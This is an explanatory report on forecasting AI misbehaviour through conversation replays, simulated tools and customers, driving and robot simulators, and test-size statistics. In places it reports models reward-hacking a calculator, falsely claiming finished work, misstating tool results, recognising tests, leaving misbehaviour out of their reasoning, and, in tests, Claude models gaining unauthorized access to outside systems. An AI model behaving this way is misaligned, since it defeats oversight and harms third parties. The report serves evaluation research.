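The main preregistered hypothesis was that the forecasts would be more accurate than assuming no change. If the forecast rate is p, and the grader flags K of N real replies, then

score = −(K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)) ÷ N

A low score means the real count would be unsurprising if the forecast were right. The forecasts scored better than the no-change assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66), so the study doesn't support the hypothesis. Common faults affect this average most. The excellent forecast for tool results roughly offset the poor one for made-up facts, and the forecast for calculator hacking made the average worse than the no-change assumption's.

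Replay forecasts had smaller errors than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. When a rate barely changes, the old rate is already a good forecast, and any bias in the simulation makes the replay forecast worse.

Replaying the old model as well may cancel out part of such a bias. For harassment, the simulated rates were 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, a fall of 3%. Applying that fall to GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 gives a forecast of 54, much closer to GPT-5.4's real rate of 63.4 than the raw forecast of 36.5. For prohibited sexual content, the same adjustment made the forecast worse, lowering it from 92 to 81 when the real rate was 110.

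The forecasts were also better than the estimates from difficult prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). But Williams and colleagues don't count this as confirmation, because they had corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the results. Before the correction, the forecasts were better in eight of nine. The team also found that it had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of made-up facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made the no-change assumption look worse than it was. The original forecasts of 6 March, the only ones from before the release, were not significantly better than either alternative.

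The worst forecasting error was for calculator hacking, with a forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 and a real rate of 35.2. GPT-5.2's real rate was 11.0, so the forecast implied a fall of about 85%, but the rate tripled. The researchers accept that errors of this size limit the method's reliability in its current form.

### Imperfect simulation and shifting conversations

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the live product, or because people's conversations change between the sample and the release. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers could measure these two errors separately by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This replay used the same model and conversations as real use, so any difference between its rate and the real rate came from the simulation. The original forecast used GPT-5.2's conversations, so the difference between it and the replay came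 from the change in conversations.

Suppose the forecast for a fault is 10 per 100,000, the replay of the new model's own conversations gives 12, and the real rate is 24. The change in conversations accounts for a factor of 1.2 and the simulation for a factor of 2, which multiply to the full error of 2.4. If the two errors go in opposite directions, they partly cancel, and a forecast can look accurate by luck.

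The largest errors came mainly from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live product, a problem they have since fixed. Tools such as web search are a harder problem because their results change over time, and the same paper tests a way to simulate these tools.

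Developers can measure the simulation error before a release by replaying the current model's conversations through that same model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later release, gives a median error of 1.2 for this check on GPT-5.5. That figure excludes error from changes in the conversations, so it isn't comparable with the median of 1.5 for full forecasts.

Conversations change even while the model stays the same. The researchers tracked the weekly rate of each fault under GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For a typical category, the rate varied more while a single model was in service than it changed from one model to the next. The change of model made the bigger difference only in the categories with the largest variation. OpenAI also adjusted the models' standing instructions and other settings during these months, so changes in what people asked explain only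 part of the variation.

A company that measures a fault for one week before and one week after a release could therefore mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the new model. Replaying the same conversations with both models avoids this mistake. The researchers now think that the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts for GPT-5.4. They used conversations from 11 December to 31 January, so even the newest were almost six weeks old when the measurement of GPT-5.4 began on 12 March.

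### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

Replays may also reduce evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the results will overstate how well it behaves in use. According to OpenAI, this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

Williams and colleagues compared real GPT-5.2 conversations, replays of such conversations with GPT-5.2, and traditional tests, including SWE-bench and a mathematics competition. They measured the model's awareness of being tested in three ways. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each record and judged whether it came from a test or from real use. One monitor searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and another searched for any reasoning about grading or oversight.

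| | Real conversations | Replays | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the record as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.89–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.03% |

The detector relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". In most of the real conversations it mistook for tests, the user was trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. So the detector nearly always recognised a traditional test, but it labelled real and replayed conversations as tests about equally often.

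This doesn't prove that replays avoid the problem. The comparison used the same model for the original conversations and the replays, but in a real forecast the new model sees earlier replies written by another model, which might give it a clue that it is being tested. Even if average awareness is low, it could be high in the few conversations where a serious fault is most likely. A model can also recognise a test without changing its behaviour, so a traditional test can still be useful when the detection rate is near 100%.

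Results for a newer model are less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff, with simulated tools. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from several models, so part of the gap between it and Astra's replays may be due to Astra itself rather than the replay. Reasoning about oversight in general was almost equally common in real and replayed traffic.

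Astra received 53% fewer flags for severe misaligned behaviour than Sol in these replays. Without the tasks where either model showed awareness, the reduction was about 57%. Expressed awareness therefore doesn't explain the improvement, but awareness that the models left out of their written reasoning still could.

Astra expressed awareness of being tested much more often in purpose-built tests run by Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation. At maximum reasoning effort, it did so in 50.6% of samples. Because of this awareness and the short time for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. Replays of real work are better evidence in this respect, although the rate of awareness in them was still 9.6%.

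### Replays with public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and users agreed to the release of their conversations. OpenAI replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations with newer models and compared the fault rates with those in its private data.

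Replaying public conversations from WildChat gave useful forecasts, but less accurate ones than replaying recent private conversations. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues report that the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with the private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

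*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. On a logarithmic scale, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The replays still reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, although the old conversations came from models without this fault. Replaying old conversations can therefore reveal faults specific to a new model.

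The forecasts were much worse for agent-related faults. Sheahan and Carroll put six categories in this group, including false claims of finished work and misstated tool results, and found errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. A few extreme misses may account for much of that figure, since the errors in most categories stayed within a factor of three in the main paper. The weakness is understandable, because about 67% of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting. An airline couldn't expect these conversations to show how a refund agent will behave when its booking database fails.

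Outsiders also generally can't see a model's full written reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to identify misaligned behaviour. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for these categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, which a grader can hardly detect without seeing the model's doubts.

Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four laboratories. Instead of using OpenAI's categories, they asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything it considered misaligned. For the 11 models with results from both methods, the ranking closely matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented conversations (rank correlation 0.97). The agreement may only mean that both methods measure general quality. Sheahan and Carroll also acknowledge that a grader from OpenAI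 might favour OpenAI's models. They repeated the ranking with another grader, o3, and got nearly the same order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out the bias.

### Privacy, graders and other laboratories

OpenAI used ChatGPT conversations only from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models. It first automatically removed account identifiers and other identifying information, and it published only overall rates. It left out temporary chats, business accounts, its own employees' ChatGPT conversations, traffic from other companies' software and conversations with attached files. These choices protect privacy, except for the exclusion of attachments, which reflects a technical limit, but they narrow what the forecasts cover. A bank with a business account can't assume that the rates apply to its own staff, who may often upload documents.

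Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it can hide errors. If a grader misses half of an agent's improper refunds in the replays, it will probably miss half of them after release too. The forecast will then look accurate even though the true rate is twice as high. As with faulty answer keys, people can find such errors only by checking some of the replies that passed. Graders that depend on written reasoning could also get worse. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning contains less evidence of its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

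Replays are also poorly suited to very rare faults. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages, and a fault that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a million replays. So the company still uses difficult prompts and deliberate attacks on its models alongside the replays.

OpenAI now uses replays in its safety reports. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it forecast that 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would violate its harassment policy, and that prohibited sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. It judged that the model still met its safety standard. But it couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. OpenAI says it will make such checks a priority. To do this, it will need to keep a working copy of each simulation and grader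 until the results after release are available.

All of these comparisons with real use come from OpenAI's own staff, data and models. Williams and colleagues encourage other laboratories to test how well public conversations predict their models' behaviour, partly because WildChat consists of ChatGPT conversations and may suit OpenAI's models best. It is unclear whether any other laboratory has checked replay forecasts against its own traffic. Sheahan and Carroll's ranking includes other companies' models, but they had no fault rates from real use for those models, so it doesn't show how often users of Claude or Gemini meet the same faults.

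## Simulating tools, users and physical surroundings

Replaying recorded text works for a single reply, because the log contains everything the model needs to read. It stops working once an agent acts, because each action changes what the agent sees next. Suppose the airline's old refund agent looked up a booking by its number. A new agent searches by the passenger's name, finds two bookings and asks the customer which one she means. The log contains neither the result of that search nor the customer's answer. If the agent then cancels the wrong booking, every later lookup should show the cancellation, but the logged lookups won't.

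Testers have to simulate whatever responds to the agent. For a refund agent, this means the software tools it calls and the customer it talks to. Testing a robot or driverless car also requires simulated physical surroundings.

### Simulated tools

Connecting a new agent to live systems would be the most realistic test, but the agent could do the damage the test is meant to forecast, such as leaking private data. Rebuilding every system exactly as it was is often impractical, because a single coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls. Williams and colleagues instead had a language model write the tools' responses, using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had been the agent in those sessions, and it also simulated the tools for the new agent, GPT-5.5.

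A language model that makes up responses from scratch can easily contradict itself, for example by listing a file and later reporting that it doesn't exist. The researchers gave the simulator four aids:

- **The original session.** If the new agent makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the recorded result, and it can adapt that result for a similar call. It can also reproduce failures such as a lost connection, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave.
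- **The code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container.** The simulator can run any command that needs no outside access and return the actual output.
- **A searchable database of calls and responses from other sessions.** This shows the simulator what a particular tool's output normally looks like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can use this to work out what a request would probably have returned.

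To measure realism, the researchers gave a judge model, based on GPT-5.4, the start of a session and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. When the simulator had none of the aids, the judge picked the simulated continuation only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had all four, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid helped by itself, and the benefits added up. The team improved the judge's instructions and the simulator's in turn over eight rounds, so the judge was not especially easy to fool.

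Parity shows that this judge couldn't tell the sessions apart, but the simulated tools could still have given wrong answers, because an invented account balance looks as plausible as the correct one. The two continuations also came from different agents, so any preference the judge had for GPT-5.5's work could have offset some flaws in the tools.

Stronger evidence comes from replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, which produced rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones. But an agent tends to repeat its own earlier tool calls, and the original session is a good guide to simulating those. The recording helps much less when a new agent takes a different path, which is also when new faults are likely to appear.

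### Simulated customers

An agent with only a few tools can be tested with working copies of them. For the original version of τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) wrote the tools as ordinary program code that reads and changes a database of invented customers, so the same call always has the same effect. They used a language model only to simulate the customer.

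The model playing the user receives an instruction that the agent can't see. In one retail task, it plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only one of these things, she prefers whichever saves her more money. The instruction also describes her as "in debt and sad today, but very brief". The model receives the conversation but not the agent's tool calls, writes one message at a time and sends a stop signal when it has finished. The grader checks the final database and whether the agent's messages included the required information. The researchers ran each retail task more than 40 times and rewrote ambiguous instructions to make sure that only one outcome was correct.

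In the next version, the simulated customer has tools too. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, added telecom tasks in which an agent might ask the customer to turn off airplane mode. The simulated customer does this on a mock phone, and the phone's state determines what the customer can then report. This leaves the language model less room to invent things. When people checked conversations for mistakes by the simulated customer, they found far fewer in the telecom tasks:

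| Tasks | Conversations checked | With any customer error | With an error that made success impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |

The agent therefore could not have succeeded in about one airline conversation in eight. Errors by the simulated customer can also go unnoticed when the agent succeeds. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores the simulated customer separately and found that the customer broke its instructions in nearly a quarter of successful runs on τ-bench tasks.

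Other simulators make fewer mistakes. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use apps, reviewers judged only 4 of 312 simulated replies (1.3%) to be wrong. This is an error rate per reply, whereas the table gives rates per conversation. At that rate, about 12% of conversations with ten replies would contain an error, which is still below the telecom figure.

Sierra has since added phone calls to the benchmark. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated caller with one of seven voices, who may interrupt, cough or speak to someone else in the room. Software adds street noise and gaps in the connection. Voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI completed 31% to 51% of 278 tasks with clear American speech and no noise, but 26% to 38% under the more realistic conditions. A text agent based on GPT-5 completed 85%. Accents lowered completion rates the most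 overall, though they hardly affected Google's agent. Reviewers of 91 failed calls attributed 79% to 90% of the failures to the agent, so most failures probably don't come from flaws in the simulated caller.

### Simulated customers compared with people

Two studies from 2026 replaced the simulated customer in τ-bench with people. The larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks, with three people per task. The agent, based on GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time. Then 31 language models played the customer in the same tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people, up to 77.8% of the time.

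The simulated customers made the agent's job easier. They tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, whereas a person might write only "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah". About 29% of people's messages were short and 15% were polite, compared with 1% and 49% of GPT-4o's. People were also more likely to blame the agent when something went wrong.

Making simulated customers more lifelike is hard. When the researchers told GPT-5 mini to behave more like the people in the study, some features improved, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Four models trained to imitate users or human behaviour gave the agent lower success rates than people did. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, attributes a similar drop in earlier work to greater realism. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute the drop in their study to the models' difficulty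 in following complex instructions. Their explanation fits their data better, because the four models also resembled people less than most others did. A lower success rate for the agent therefore doesn't by itself show that a simulator is better.

The second study, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), examined which people simulated customers resemble. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria completed retail tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who speak Standard American English and 39.4% with Black Americans who speak African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second comes from only 22 people. Differences between countries were not statistically significant. An airline that tests its agent with one simulated customer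 could easily miss such a gap between groups of real customers.

The choice of simulator also affects the measured success rate. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Two companies that test the same agent with different simulated customers could therefore get results almost nine percentage points apart.

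### Driving and robotics simulators

Recorded data have the same limitation for driverless cars as for refund agents. Developers can feed camera recordings to new software and see whether it recognises a pedestrian. But if the new software brakes earlier than the car that made the recording did, the rest of the recording shows the pedestrian at the wrong distance.

In scenario-based simulation, testers describe a situation, such as another car cutting in, and vary that car's speed, its distance and how wet the road is. Ten values for each give 1,000 versions, far more than would be practical to stage on a track. In each version, the driving software controls a simulated car. The simulator repeatedly calculates how the cars move and what the sensors would detect, and the software responds to the simulated sensor data.

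To validate a simulator, testers stage some scenarios on a track or road, reproduce them in the simulator and compare the results. Which results they compare depends on the simulator's purpose. According to *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), a simulator for driving decisions should reproduce how vehicles move and react, while one for perception should reproduce how well the system recognises objects, including how much recognition worsens in bad conditions.

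The measure used to compare a simulation with reality also matters. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a platform that combines virtual and physical tests, and compares the platform's results with road data using several measures, including correlation and Theil's inequality coefficient. Correlation shows whether two speed curves rise and fall together, so it is still perfect if the simulated car is always 5 km/h too fast. Theil's coefficient accounts for the size of the gap and can separate a constant bias from other errors.

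Guidelines from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe recommend comparing virtual and physical tests, and ask developers to justify any conclusions that go beyond the scenarios they compared. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), which cites these guidelines, adds that tests with the same modelling error don't count as independent evidence. For example, if a simulator overestimates how well a car brakes, running more simulated stops won't reveal the error.

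Robotics researchers increasingly use world models, neural networks that generate video of what would happen after a robot's next movement. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compares a world model's results with real ones for six policies, the programs that choose a robot's movements. The researchers ran each policy in the same 90 real sessions. They then gave the world model the first image and the policy's sequence of actions from each session, and GPT-5 judged from the generated video whether the robot had succeeded. Simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983 across the six policies.

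Because the world model received ready-made sequences of actions, this test doesn't show how the policies would respond to its images. *RoboWorld* (2026) tested this by having each policy choose its next action from the latest generated image. The simulated results for eight policies had a correlation of 0.989 with a leaderboard based on real robots. The comparison took 100 hours on a high-end graphics processor, so a developer could use such a simulator to choose which policies to test on a real robot.

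### Right on average, wrong where failures occur

Correlations this high can coexist with large errors. *PrimeSim* (2026) tested an existing world model whose results had a correlation of 0.91 with the reference results but underrated the three best policies by 12 to 18 percentage points. The reference results came from another simulator rather than real robots. When compared with real robots, simulators have tended to overestimate how well policies perform. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that both of the world models it tested made tasks easier than they were in reality.

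One cause is that world models can show failed attempts as successes. In *DreamTrue* (2026), existing world models generated videos in which a robot completed its task after failing to grasp the object. The problem was worst where success rates were low. Extra training reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 points, again measured against another simulator.

Conventional driving simulators can have a similar problem. Suppose a simulator uses a friction coefficient of 0.8 for a road where the real value is 0.7. Braking from 54 km/h, the simulated car stops in 14.3 metres, while the real car needs 16.4. Both stop in time if an obstacle is 30 metres away, but if it is 15.3 metres away, the simulated car stops a metre short and the real car hits the obstacle at about 14 km/h. When most scenarios leave plenty of room, the simulator will agree with the track in nearly all of them and be wrong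 in the few with little room to stop, where accuracy matters most.

A simulation's errors can also cancel out in the average. Suppose the airline's agent succeeds with 95% of 900 ordinary customers and 40% of 100 angry ones, but in a simulation it succeeds with 91% of the ordinary customers and 76% of the angry ones. The overall success rate is 89.5% in both cases, but the agent fails 60 real angry customers and only 24 simulated ones. An update that calms angry customers would therefore look much less useful in the simulation than it really is.

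Seshadri and colleagues found something similar. They chose 18 tasks on which the agent's success rate with simulated customers ranged evenly from 0% to 100%, with an average of 50%. The average with people in the United States was close, at 45.2%. But with people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks it had always failed in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on those with a simulated success rate of 60%. Part of the first gap is probably chance, because the researchers had run each task just five times in simulation and the agent failed some tasks every time by bad luck. There were also only three tasks at each simulated success rate.

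People who play a customer for a study are given a goal, so they have little reason to lose interest and leave. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. Chen stopped a sample of these conversations at several points and had a language model write the customer's next message. Another model then rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

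The simulated messages were too keen by an average of 0.09 points for customers who eventually bought and 0.40 points for those who didn't. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of their messages, compared with 13.5% for simulated ones. The simulator didn't invent purchases, but it portrayed customers who were about to leave as still undecided. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers seemed to be considering the offer, compared with 45% of real ones. A company that relied on the simulation would overestimate the value of pushy sales tactics.

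Chen also told the simulator that customers could be impatient or uninterested. This reduced the average error to about a fifth, but the difference between buyers and non-buyers hardly changed, because the simulated buyers now seemed too reluctant. Results were similar with a different simulator model and with a different judge model. The data come from one company, and refund customers may be less inclined to walk away because the airline owes them money.

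The usual checks on simulators can miss such faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced ten faults into a simulated user, such as approving broken work or ignoring the real user's requirements. Four existing sets of checks each detected at most six faults, and none detected when the simulated user favoured one agent over the others. The researchers' own checks detected all ten, but this is less surprising because they were designed after the researchers found these gaps. The researchers also compared six simulators on 351 real work sessions and found that the one that ranked agents most accurately was not the one that behaved most like real users.

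A tester therefore needs to compare individual failures as well as averages. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) does this by checking whether the same conversations fail with real and simulated users, and whether the user, the agent or the software caused each failure. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend testing broadly with simulators, then testing with people on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every area. The airline could run 5,000 simulated conversations and have people repeat 200 of them, including many that passed in the simulation.

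### Realism and containment

Making a simulation more realistic can also make it more dangerous. Of the four aids in OpenAI's experiment, read-only access to network services carries the most obvious risk. The agent can't change those services, but its requests can still leak private data, for example in a web address. Cutting off all outside access is safer, but the agent may fail because a service is missing, or detect that it is being tested.

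Testers can also be wrong about how isolated a test is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organisations' systems during tests. This was possible because a configuration error had connected the tests to the internet, although the models' instructions described them as offline simulations.

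The instruction "this is a simulation" is therefore no substitute for a technical barrier. Before each round of tests, the airline could try to reach the internet and its live booking system from inside the test environment, and cancel the round if either attempt succeeds. It can keep much of the realism by giving the agent a copy of the booking database with invented customers and a payment tool that returns the usual confirmation but has no connection to a bank.

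## How many test cases a reliability claim needs

Simulated tools and customers let the airline test its refund agent thousands of times without risking money. The number of tests it needs depends on how rare a failure it wants to rule out. A few hundred tests can show that the agent usually works, but it takes millions to show that the agent pays the wrong person less than once in a million tasks.

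### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails each task with probability p, independently of the other tasks. The chance that it completes n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers look for the failure rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), so np is about −ln 0.05, or 3.0. Therefore

95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3/n

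| Cases without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Compared with a target of one per million |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1%, or 10,000 per million | 10,000 times too high |
| 100,000 | 30 per million | 30 times too high |
| 3 million | 1 per million | Meets the target |

An agent that passes 300 tests may fail far less than 1% of the time, but the tests can't rule out a failure rate of 1%. Sheahan and Carroll apply the same arithmetic to their 100,000 replayed conversations and find that a fault with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

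One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. If one case failed, the airline would need 4.7 million cases to support the same claim. An agent that averages exactly one failure per million tasks has a 5% chance of completing 3 million without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would have to fail about once in 28 million tasks, so developers must usually beat a target by a wide margin to prove that they have met it.

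### Confidence intervals for a success rate

When failures are common enough to count, testers can calculate a 95% confidence interval for the success rate s:

s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

An agent that passes 170 of 200 tasks has a measured pass rate of 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of ± 4.9 points, or roughly 80% to 90%. If testers repeated the whole test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many tasks.

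*HiBayES* (2025) criticises evaluations that report a figure such as 82% accuracy without the number of cases or the uncertainty. If a company requires 80% accuracy, a score of 82% on 100 cases is weak evidence that the model meets the requirement, because the 95% interval runs from about 74% to 90%. On 10,000 cases, the interval runs from 81.2% to 82.8%, so the model has met the requirement.

The formula is inaccurate near 0% and 100%. For 300 successes in 300 cases, it gives a margin of error of zero, although the failure rate could be as high as 1%. In such cases, testers should use the rule of three or an exact binomial interval.

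### The items tested and the wider population of tasks

The NIST publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the similar questions the benchmark might have contained. An airline that wants to know whether an update handles its 200 standard test requests better needs benchmark accuracy. To predict results on new requests, it needs generalized accuracy, which is less certain because a different 200 requests might have been easier or harder.

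If testers run each of n questions K times, the squared standard errors are

benchmark accuracy: W/(nK)

generalized accuracy: B/n + W/(nK)

W is the within-question variance, which comes from an agent answering the same question inconsistently. B is the between-question variance, which comes from some questions being harder than others. Running each question more times reduces only the part that contains W.

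Suppose two agents attempt 200 requests five times each, and both succeed 85% of the time. The first agent solves the same 170 requests every time and always fails the other 30. Its 800 extra runs don't improve the airline's estimate of how often it will solve new requests, so the margin is still ±4.9 points. The second agent has an 85% chance of success on every request, so its 1,000 runs count as 1,000 independent cases and the margin is ±2.2 points. Most agents fall between these two.

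NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, describes a set of language models that averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether logical arguments were valid. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their success varied more across the table questions. A tester with money for more runs should therefore favour new questions on the table test, while repeated runs would help more on the logic test.

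Testers often calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. Keller and colleagues compared this method with others on 22 language models and three benchmarks, and found that it is valid for generalized accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The researchers also used mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model. These gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, but they require more assumptions about the data, which testers have to check.

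Even generalized accuracy applies only to questions like those in the benchmark. If the airline's test requests are all in English, no confidence interval will account for customers who write in Portuguese.

### A correction for related cases

Rewordings of one request are also worth less than new requests. To correct for this, testers can divide the number of cases by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

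Here m is the number of cases in each group of related cases, and r is the correlation between results within a group. Suppose the airline writes five versions of each of 200 requests, the agent passes 85% of the 1,000 cases, and r is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 1,000 cases are equivalent to about 333 independent ones. The margin of error grows by a factor of √3, from ±2.2 to ±3.8 points. Writing more versions of the same 200 requests would add little, because at this correlation they can be equivalent to at most 200/0.5 = 400 independent cases.

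If none of the 1,000 cases fails, testers can't estimate r, because the results don't vary. The safest approach is then to count only the 200 original requests, which raises the upper bound from 0.3% to 3/200, or 1.5%.

Failures also cluster in time. Pan and colleagues analysed two years of Californian reports of disengagements, in which a self-driving test car leaves autonomous mode. For Waymo, the variance of the monthly counts was 2.03 times what independent events would produce. To correct for this, the researchers multiplied the standard error of the trend by √2.03, raising it from 0.011 to 0.016. Waymo's improvement of about 2% a month had looked weakly significant, but after the correction they could not distinguish it from zero. Pony AI's counts were even more clustered, but its improvement was large enough to remain significant.

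Adding test tasks reduces only the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) examines how far the ranking of AI models depends on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions. It uses 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks and scores rankings on a scale where 1 means that a ranking would stay the same under new conditions. Rankings of complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, scored 0.94 to 0.99. Rankings of the underlying models scored only 0.15 to 0.84, and even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the scores by at most about 0.10.

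With unlimited tasks, the score on one benchmark is

V/(V + S/a)

where V is the variance from lasting differences between models, S is the variance from some models suiting some scaffolds better, and a is the number of scaffolds. If V and S are equal, two scaffolds limit the score to 0.67 and four to 0.80. An airline that buys a finished agent can ignore this problem, but one that plans to put a model into its own software can't. For ranking models across different kinds of task, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected score from 0.44 to 0.75.

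### The limits of testing for very rare failures

Engineers met these limits long before current AI. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Software that just meets this requirement runs for about 10 billion hours on average before it fails. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait about 114 years on average for one failure.

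The two NASA researchers also asked whether developers could extrapolate from the decline in failures as they fix bugs. In one program, the failure rate per input was 98% after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that tests find the most frequent faults first, so each further improvement takes longer. A fix can also introduce a new fault. If the airline finds a failure after 2 million clean cases and repairs the agent, it can't simply carry those cases over to the repaired version.

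Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a clean record says about the future. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the chance that a system will run for another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, there is a 50% chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failure. For a 50% chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to see the system run that long without failing.

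*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, applies similar statistics to self-driving cars. The table shows how many miles the cars would need to drive to support three kinds of claim with 95% confidence.

| Rate for human drivers in the US, per 100 million miles | To show the rate is no higher, if no failures occur | To estimate a similar rate to within 20% | To show a rate 20% lower |
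|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million | 8.8 billion | 11 billion |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million | 125 million | 161 million |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million | 51 million | 65 million |

The 275 million miles come from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. The last column also assumes an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't demonstrate before release that cars are safe in terms of deaths and injuries. A fleet of 10,000 cars would cover the 275 million miles in about six weeks, but a company with that many cars on the road has usually released them already.

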